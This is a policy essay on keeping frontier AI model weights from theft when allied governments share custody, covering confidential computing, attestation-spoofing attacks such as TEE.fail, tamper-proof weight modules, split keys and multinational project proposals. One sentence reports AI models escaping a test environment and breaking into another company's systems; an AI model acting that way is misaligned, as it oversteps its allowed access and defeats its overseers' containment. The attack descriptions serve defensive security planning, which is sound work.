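The protection slows models only slightly if engineers set the system up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same eight-chip machine with the protection on and off. Answering questions was about 1% to 3% slower with a good configuration and 30% to 40% slower with standard software. Training was 10% to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service, and they did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

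Gekker and colleagues note that confidential computing also lets customers verify that nobody at the provider can read their data, which might make remote access acceptable to some ministries. But it also prevents the provider from watching for misuse or distillation.

An ally's independence under sealed hosting depends on who controls the decryption key. If the machine needs a new key from the developer every time it restarts, an American order like June's could still stop it. If it can restart without one, the developer can no longer shut the model down. A key that worked for six months would let the ally keep using the model through a short dispute and still let the developer retire the copy eventually.

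### When the host can open the machine

Chip makers designed this protection mainly for cloud data centres. Customers there may distrust the cloud company's software and administrators, but they rely on the company to keep intruders away from the machines. Under sealed hosting, a government guards the building, and the protection must also stop that government from getting the weights.

Research published since 2025 shows that this is a serious weakness. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that captures data passing between the processor and memory of current Intel and AMD servers. It cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers obtained the secret that an Intel server uses to prove it is genuine, and could then make an unprotected machine pass the checks, including Nvidia's. In sealed hosting, a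 developer fooled this way would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The host could then decrypt the files it already had, without extracting terabytes of weights from protected memory.

AMD and Intel do not dispute the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Intel's products do not promise to stop such attacks either. These positions are reasonable for a guarded data centre, but they give a developer little assurance against a host government.

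Changing the hardware will take time. Chuang and colleagues report that a software update cannot correct the underlying weakness in existing Intel processors. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. The AI chips may need better protection too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND finding that the security features already on such chips do not protect the chips' operation from physical attack.

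Attackers do not always need physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a fundamental secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Encryption inside the machine still makes theft harder. Before it was available, researchers showed that they could reconstruct models by watching the traffic between a computer's components. This is now more difficult, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

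A seal is therefore more useful against outside hackers than against people inside the building. Suppose a ministry with a usable copy has a 15% yearly risk of theft, with 10 points coming from hackers on its network and 5 from people who can reach the machines. If sealing the model stopped 95% of the thefts by hackers and none of the others, the ministry's risk would fall to 5.5%. If the developer's own risk was 2%, the combined risk of theft from either place would fall from 16.7% to 7.4%.

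Sakurai proposes a way to stop thieves from passing off their own machine as a trusted organisation's. The organisation registers the identity number of each processor it owns, and the developer sends keys only to registered processors. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took a few milliseconds. The proposal would help against a criminal posing as a ministry, but it assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's own machines, so it offers no protection if the ministry itself is the attacker.

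Guards could provide some of the protection the chips lack. The developer, or several allied governments together, could staff the building and keep any one country's technicians from working on the machines alone. If this halved the physical risk in the example, the ministry's risk would fall to 3% and the total to 4.9%. But a host government could still overrule foreign guards on its own territory.

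A friendly government would have reasons not to break the seal, since doing so could end its access to later models and damage the alliance. Its strongest motive for breaking the seal would probably be fear of being cut off. A government could also work on the seal for months in a well-equipped laboratory without worrying about the police. If it succeeded, it would have a usable copy that others could steal, and the developer might not know the copy existed.

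### A tamper-proof module for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module" for cases where confidential computing is not strong enough. The module would store the weights and do all of the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. It would take in questions and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights. The weights would be stored in memory that the maker could write only once, separate from the memory for questions and intermediate results.

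The design should give attackers fewer potential flaws to exploit. A server with confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them may expose the weights. The module would have no general-purpose operating system and would perform only the few operations a language model needs. Its designers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it behave as intended, which is impractical for an ordinary processor. If sensors detected an attempt to open the case, the module would erase its secrets.

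Banks and governments already use tamper-resistant devices to store encryption keys, but their chips are fairly simple. A weight module would need to be as powerful as a full AI chip. Since a two-terabyte model takes up eleven of today's chips, engineers would have to enclose a whole group of them or connect several modules without exposing the weights between them. Cooling the enclosure without leaving a way in would also be difficult.

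No one can buy such a module yet. According to Gekker and colleagues, leading firms estimate that they will need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance that could stop a leading state. The complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it should reduce performance by less than about 10%. Like the black-box centrifuges that Urenco operates abroad, the module would be tested hardest by a host with a strong reason to open the case.

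Even a perfect module would not stop the host from distilling the model. No provider would be monitoring the questions, so the module itself would have to limit its output. It could hide the model's step-by-step reasoning or restrict its speed. At 100 tokens a second, a host would need more than three years to collect ten billion tokens. But that speed is enough for only a handful of people at once, so a limit low enough to prevent distillation might make the model nearly useless to a ministry.

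### Dividing a key among nine governments

Split custody avoids relying on one host. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two members should be able to recover it. The person dividing the secret chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it. The first member gets (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses the axis at 7. One member alone cannot recover the secret, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

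To require six members, the method uses a curve instead of a line:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret, and the other five coefficients are random numbers. Six points are enough to work out all six unknowns, but with only five, there is still a curve through them for every possible value of s. In practice, computers do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that a share gives no hint of the secret's size.

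Each share is as long as the secret, so nine shares of a two-terabyte model would total 18 terabytes. An alliance would do better to encrypt the weights and divide the key, which is usually only 32 bytes long. It could then store the encrypted weights in several places without giving any host a usable copy.

Suppose nine governments each hold one share, any six shares are enough, and each government has an independent 5% chance of losing its share to the same thief within a year. The chance that the thief obtains at least six is

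P = Σ C(9, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁹⁻ʲ, for j = 6 to 9

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j governments out of nine. The result is about one in 870,000. If all nine governments held usable copies with the same risk, the chance of at least one theft would be 37%.

The table compares thresholds. In the third column, half of each government's risk is assumed to come from causes that expose all nine shares at once.

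| Shares needed | Chance of theft if failures are unrelated | Chance if half the risk has a common cause | Governments needed to block use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same risk as nine usable copies) | 37% | 22% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.84% | 2.6% | 7 |
| 6 | 1 in 870,000 | 2.5% | 4 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 billion | 2.5% | 1 |

The figure of one in 870,000 depends almost entirely on the failures being unrelated. If even a hundredth of each government's risk had a common cause, the chance of losing six shares would be about one in 2,000. Once common causes account for half the risk, requiring more than three shares makes almost no difference. One common cause could be a flaw in the program that all nine governments use to store their shares.

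A thief can also collect shares over several years. If the governments keep the same shares for three years, the chance that a thief obtains six is about one in 2,100. The governments can reduce this risk by issuing new shares of the same key every year that cannot be combined with the old ones. The three-year chance is then about one in 290,000. But each government would have to destroy its old share, and the others could not check that it had.

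Requiring six shares gives any four governments a veto, which at least one proposal for a multinational project would use. A veto helps if the aim is to stop one country from using the model alone, and an ally might prefer this to letting Washington cut off access by itself. However, the same rule could leave the alliance unable to restart the model in a crisis. If each government independently had a 10% chance of being unavailable, at least four would be unavailable 0.8% of the time. But a political dispute could easily split the members into blocs and make deadlock much more likely.

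### Running a divided model

Dividing the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. To run the model normally, someone has to recover the key and decrypt the weights. *CloakLM* explains that a machine loads the weights into its chips' memory when the service starts and keeps them there while the service runs. If thousands of officials used a model every day, its weights would almost always be in memory.

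Suppose three data centres run the model for all nine governments, each with an independent 3% yearly risk of theft. The chance of at least one theft is 8.7%, and the one-in-870,000 chance of losing the key adds almost nothing. This is far below the 37% for nine usable copies, but the improvement comes from using three better-guarded sites instead of nine, with most governments relying on remote access. An alliance could get the same benefit without dividing the key.

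Splitting the key would still protect backups and older models that nobody was running. It would also prevent any one government from using the encrypted files to set up a new site on its own. Without protective hardware, it could not stop a country that hosted a running site from copying the weights there. The governments could send their shares directly to such hardware, which would recover the key without revealing it to anyone. If this cut each site's risk from 3% to 1%, the total for three sites would fall to about 3%. The arrangement would then depend on the same hardware as sealed hosting.

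Secure multiparty computation lets several parties run a model without ever putting its weights together. Each party sees only its own share of the numbers. Suppose a weight of 7 is split into one party's 3 and another's 4, and the model must multiply it by 5. One party calculates 15 and the other calculates 20, without either learning the weight, and the two results add up to the correct answer, 35.

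A language model needs many more steps, and most are harder to divide among the parties. The parties also have to hide the intermediate results, which could reveal the weights. They must exchange messages to multiply or compare two hidden numbers, and a model performs an enormous number of these operations for each word.

Published results show how slow and expensive this is. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token, or roughly three quarters of a word, from a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters. SIGMA, a system from the same period that used graphics chips, took under a minute per token with a 13-billion-parameter model. At one minute per token, a 750-word answer would take nearly 17 hours. If two parties each used one chip at $3 an hour, that answer would cost about $100, compared with less than half a cent by RAND's 2024 estimate for running a model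 normally.

A trillion-parameter model has about 77 times as many parameters as the larger of those two, so it would probably be slower. Researchers may have found faster methods since, but these would need to be thousands of times faster before people could comfortably use a frontier model this way. Joint computation might be practical sooner for a rare and important task, such as checking whether two governments hold the same model. Joint computation also requires fast connections between the custodians, but much of weight security depends on limiting how fast data can leave.

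A cheaper method would give each of nine sites a different part of the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so one site could run the first few layers, send the result to the next site, and so on. If each transfer took a twentieth of a second, the transfers would add about half a second per token, or seven and a half minutes for a 750-word answer. A thief would need all nine parts, although someone with eight might manage to train a replacement for the ninth. Any one government could stop the model by switching off its site. The draft SL5 standard would not allow this design because it requires the machines that run a model to be in a single facility.

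## How proposals for multinational custody deal with theft

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published at least five plans for governments to develop advanced AI together. Most were designed to stop one country from controlling the technology or to protect others from being cut off, with much less attention to theft. But a plan's rules for where the model runs and who can decrypt it largely determine how many places a thief could steal it from.

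### Nine founders and a divided key

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detailed plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a worldwide satellite communications system. Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

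No founder would hold a usable copy of the stored weights. The project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, and two thirds of the founders (six of nine) would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

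In MacAskill's plan, the divided weights and the switches are meant to keep the United States from seizing the data centres once the project has created AGI. The plan relies on "very strong" security to stop outside thieves. The draft treaty defines a secure model as one that nobody could steal even with a state-level cyberattack. This standard is close to SL5, which RAND thought in 2024 was not achievable.

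The divided key would restrain the United States least while the model was running, because half of the chips holding the decrypted weights would be in the United States. An American government willing to break the treaty could copy the weights from those chips unless protective hardware prevented it. The other founders could switch off the project's data centres, but not the other American machines that could run the copy.

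The rule would also let the other eight founders decrypt the weights without the United States, since any six founders could do so, a consequence MacAskill does not discuss. Washington could legally block a release, because it would have 52% of the votes and a release would need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders. But the key would not enforce that veto. The project could fix this by locking the weights with two keys, one held by the United States and the other divided among the remaining eight founders. Washington could then refuse to use its key, which would restore its power to deny the others access.

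The switches would give saboteurs a target. If any one founder could shut the project down, an attacker would need to compromise only the least secure of nine governments. If each government had a 2% chance of misusing its switch in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be 16.6%. Requiring several founders to act together would lower that risk, but would also slow their response to a real seizure. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. MacAskill is also less sure than before that an international project is desirable.

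MacAskill concedes that more actors could make security harder than in a purely American government project. But the plan would also remove custodians, because members would give up their separate frontier projects, much as in the merger that Davidson and Hadshar considered. The net effect depends heavily on the number of sites running the model, which the plan leaves open. If each site had an independent 3% yearly risk of theft, going from three sites to nine would raise the combined yearly risk from 8.7% to 24%. MacAskill also does not explain how the contractor's engineers would train and test a model whose weights they could not decrypt unless six governments agreed.

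One part of the plan is meant to reduce the motive for theft. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits, cheap use of some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would agree not to launch cyberattacks on members or train frontier models without permission. This might persuade a state that mainly feared being left behind, but it would not deter criminals or a state that wanted the newest model for its own military.

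The original Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that an AI project give full technological access to a few founders and less to later members. They leave open how the project should limit the spread of dangerous technology. If full access included training methods, engineers from nine countries would know those secrets, and dividing a key among the countries would not protect them.

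### An American site for the allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. All the partnership's data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect the buildings and networks and vet the staff. Belfield expects that spreading the machines over several countries would cost more and weaken security. The US government would make the final decisions. Allies would contribute money, researchers and chips, and their main protection would be the right to withdraw.

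Belfield judges this partnership less secure than a purely national project but more secure than a private company, without estimating the size of the differences. The argument about companies is more detailed. Government sites can require citizenship, ask staff intrusive questions about their finances and drug use, and ban personal phones. Belfield argues that a company that did this voluntarily would lose researchers and might break discrimination law. These advantages come from government control, so an allied project on American soil could have them too. It would also add foreign staff and partners. Belfield acknowledges the precedent of Klaus Fuchs but notes that several other atomic spies were American.

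Belfield leaves open how the partnership would share the model, which determines how many usable copies there would be. The partnership could give users in every member country remote access, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which could retrain the model and offer it to local users. If the project and eight licensed holders each had an independent 2% yearly risk of theft, sending out the weights would raise the yearly risk of at least one theft from 2% to 16.6%.

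Belfield compares the second option, sending weights to licensed agencies, to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. The comparison makes sending weights look safer than it is. Reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, but a licensed agency would already have the complete model and could copy it without anything going missing. Belfield wants inspectors to watch for copying and dangerous retraining, but sets no security level for the agencies, although the project's own site must be able to resist state espionage.

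Belfield's preferred precedent is the F-35 programme, in which allies that pay more get more technology and earlier deliveries. The programme lost data through American and Australian suppliers, so a partnership that copied it would need security rules for each licensed holder's contractors as well as for the holders themselves.

Like MacAskill, Belfield would eventually reduce the number of frontier projects. The partnership would get priority in buying the most advanced chips, and rival developers would have to join it or build smaller models. Belfield expects this to reduce the number from perhaps four to one. With only remote access for allies, this plan probably has the lowest theft risk of the five, but it would leave them exposed to orders like the one that cut them off from Anthropic's models in June 2026.

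### Projects without the United States

The three other plans are meant to end that dependence. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized economies combine their researchers, data and computing power. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member state, mainly to bring enough good researchers together. This would also limit the number of places from which model weights could be stolen.

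The founders would decide what happens to finished models. They could license them, run them centrally and give members access, release them openly, or combine these approaches. This choice affects the risk of theft more than anything else in the plan. Central operation could keep the weights at one or two sites, while licensing could put a usable copy in every member country. Open release would leave nothing to steal, but it would make the model available to everyone, including those a custodian might have wanted to keep it from.

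Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration and set no security standard for the weights. They also see a benefit in members having different interests, because this would make it hard for them to withhold a model from everyone else. If the model were dangerous, those differences could be a weakness, because one determined member might push for a release that the others thought reckless. Abecassis and colleagues predict that security agencies in the leading AI states will press developers not to publish such models; a successful partnership would face the same pressure.

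Leicht's $500 billion project would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. A single developer, run like a private company, would build the models, and the members' national security authorities would protect it. The project would need about three million advanced chips in several host countries. Some members might want secure data centres at home for national security work. Leicht does not say whether the developer or the host government would control the weights at those sites, and the budget covers only "somewhat secure" data centres.

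The project would hire most of its staff from existing frontier companies, partly to gain those companies' methods. Leicht calls this a mostly legal form of industrial espionage. People who left the project could take its methods with them in the same way. The plan allows for about 3,150 researchers and technical staff. If all of them had access to the weights and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be 27%. Limiting access to 100 people would reduce it to 1%.

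Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members favourable deals to leave the project. The proposed defence is to have members commit money and infrastructure that they could not take back. That might make leaving expensive, but it would not stop a departing host from keeping a copy of the weights. A project that Washington opposed also could not count on American intelligence to identify spies, the way American codebreakers identified the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs.

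Leicht expects the project's first model to be a few months behind the frontier, so stealing it would add little to what thieves could get elsewhere. That would give the project some time to improve its security before it reached the frontier, which it might do after about two years. Meanwhile, Leicht suggests, the project could offer to run American companies' coding models in its own data centres to get better access to them. An American developer that agreed would be placing its weights with a future competitor. Leicht considers the project unlikely to happen.

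In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, give a further reason for joint development: even reliable access to American models would give Sweden no say in how developers train and test them. They propose that a small group of countries share the costs, access and main decisions, and guarantee every member the use of the resulting models. They do not discuss who would hold the weights or how to protect them.

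No single European site has enough power to train a frontier model, so the proposals suggest that data centres in several countries train one together. In a common form of this technique, each site trains its own full copy and the sites regularly combine their changes. Every site would then hold a usable copy of the model before its release, when the weights are most valuable to a thief.

The sites would also have to exchange a great deal of data, even though weight security depends largely on restricting what leaves a building. For a two-terabyte model, sending a full set of changes once a day would take about 185 megabits per second, enough for a thief with access to the connection to take the whole model in a day. Engineers can compress the changes, and encrypting the links between sites would keep out eavesdroppers, but neither would stop an intruder at one of the sites. Hatz and Andersson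 Lipcsey note that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest models.

On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Seven European countries are behind the non-profit venture, which will combine public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the expected start of work in the second quarter of 2027. Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier would cost about 400 times as much. The laboratory's first models will therefore probably trail the best American ones, which would give its members time to settle who holds the weights before a theft could do much harm.

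### The five plans compared

| Plan | Who would hold usable copies | Where the model would run | Who could act alone | Security required | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Nobody in storage, but running sites would have decrypted weights | Founding countries, half of it in the United States | A host able to copy running weights | Resistance to state-level cyberattacks | Number of sites, and how contractors would work with the weights |
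| Belfield | The American site, and perhaps a licensed holder in each country | The United States, and perhaps licensed holders' sites | The United States, and any licensed holder | Resistance to state espionage at the main site | Security level for licensed holders |
| Abecassis and colleagues | For the founders to decide | A few core facilities, and perhaps licensees' sites | Depends on how the founders share the model | No standard for weights | Who guards the weights, and against whom |
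| Leicht | The joint developer, and perhaps national sites | Several host countries | Possibly any host | Protection by members' security authorities | Control of national sites, and copies kept by members that leave |
| Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey | Not specified | Training across several countries | Not specified | None stated | Custody and theft |

None of the five proposals sets out a test that a government must pass before it hosts the model or receives weights. The January 2025 US rule on weights stored abroad was more specific, though it was too weak to stop a leading state.

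### The case for one custodian

Losing access to a model is usually temporary, unlike a theft of its weights. The American order in June lasted less than three weeks, and allies could still use open models in the meantime. An alliance that starts with one custodian can also add others later, when it knows more about the attackers and its members' security, but it can't reliably take back copies it has already shared.

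A single custodian can also respond faster because it can dismiss a careless administrator or disconnect a building without negotiating with eight other governments. If the weights leak, everyone knows who lost them. When A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge secrets, Britain and West Germany had to wait for the Dutch to tell them.

Allies might get much of what they want without their own copy. They could pay part of the cost in return for a share of the profits, a vote on how the project uses the model, and a contract guaranteeing access. But the custodian's government can break the contract, and the dispute can last for years, as Iran's with France over Eurodif did.

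### The case for several

Secrecy helps keep outsiders from stealing a model, but it does not stop the model's custodian from misusing it. According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a project whose AGI quickly led to far more capable systems could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the rest of the world unless others acted quickly. Anyone who finds this plausible has reason to fear perfect security around a single government's model, because it would prevent other countries from catching up by theft. A less dramatic danger is that a government with the only frontier model could threaten to cut off access to it during a trade dispute.

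Excluding an ally may also fail to keep the number of custodians at one, because the ally may build its own frontier model. Suppose that a single American custodian has a 2% yearly risk of theft, a joint project with two equally secure sites has a 4% risk, and a separate allied project would have a 6% risk. If the American and allied projects both existed, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 7.9%. The joint project would therefore be safer if the chance that an excluded ally would build its own model were more than about one in three. This assumes that joining would stop the ally from building its own model, and that the ally's model would be as valuable to a thief as the American one.

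Assured access and shared control require different arrangements. A government that fears being cut off wants a usable copy on its own machines, while one that fears misuse by a partner wants no partner to have a usable copy, because a partner that can run the model alone can ignore a veto. Nine usable copies would protect each holder from being cut off, but would also let each holder retrain the model or use it in ways the others opposed.

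### Designs that keep most of the benefits

An alliance could avoid most of this conflict by having a joint body run the model at two or three sites in different countries, with every member using it remotely. If one host stopped serving foreign users, the other sites would continue. This table uses invented probabilities. Each site or national copy has an independent 2% yearly risk of theft, and each host has an independent 10% yearly chance of stopping foreign use.

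| Arrangement | At least one theft in a year | Non-host members lose full service | Computing power needed, compared with normal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 2.0% | 10% | 100% |
| Two sites, each able to serve everyone | 4.0% | 1.0% | 200% |
| Three sites, any two able to serve everyone | 5.9% | 2.8% | 150% |
| A usable copy in each of nine countries | 16.6% | No non-host members | At least 100% |

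Adding a second site lowers the chance of losing access by nine percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about two. The second site is worthwhile if losing access is more than about a fifth as harmful as a theft. Replacing the two sites with nine national copies would remove the remaining one-point chance of losing access but raise the chance of theft by almost 13 points. That change would be worthwhile only if losing access was more than twelve times as harmful as a theft.

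The sites protect access only if each host makes its own decisions. A second data centre abroad would not have helped in June if the same American company had run it. The joint body would need to own the weights, or hold a licence that no single government could cancel, and be able to run the model without the developer's staff. It would also need enough spare chips to replace a lost site. A frontier developer would probably demand a high price for giving up that much control, and the US government would have to permit the transfer.

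A host could still seize the site on its territory and obtain a usable copy. Mixed teams and, in time, protective hardware would make that harder, and having only two or three hosts would limit the number of governments that could try.

MacAskill's divided key could serve as insurance for such a project. An ally could store an encrypted copy of the weights without running it, and the members would each hold a share of the key. Until the copy was decrypted in an emergency, a thief would need both the file and enough shares of the key. If the United States cut the others off, six of the remaining eight founders could decrypt the copy and run it on their own machines. The project would have to update the stored copy whenever it produced a new model and keep enough computing power ready to run it. The United States would give up much of its power to withdraw access, which may be why it would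 refuse.

A joint custodian would also be powerful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global AI project would need coordination that may be unprecedented, and could become powerful compared with any single member. A joint board prevents one government from controlling the model, but makes it important who controls the board. MacAskill's rule requiring two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders is one safeguard, although it could also produce deadlock.

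Some countries may care more about sharing the profits than about being able to run the model during a crisis. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting investors from around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, within rules set by the host government. This would not give anyone else a copy of the weights, so it should barely affect the risk of theft. But foreign shareholders could not keep using the model if the host government ordered the company to cut them off.

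Governments can also cooperate on defences without sharing weights. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends international work on verification technology, citing existing expertise in Britain, the United States and France. The United States and the Soviet Union, then rivals, did something similar in 1988 when they jointly tested ways of using earthquake sensors to check compliance with a nuclear test treaty. Software mathematically proved to behave as intended could protect American and French data centres equally well, whether or not they held the same model.
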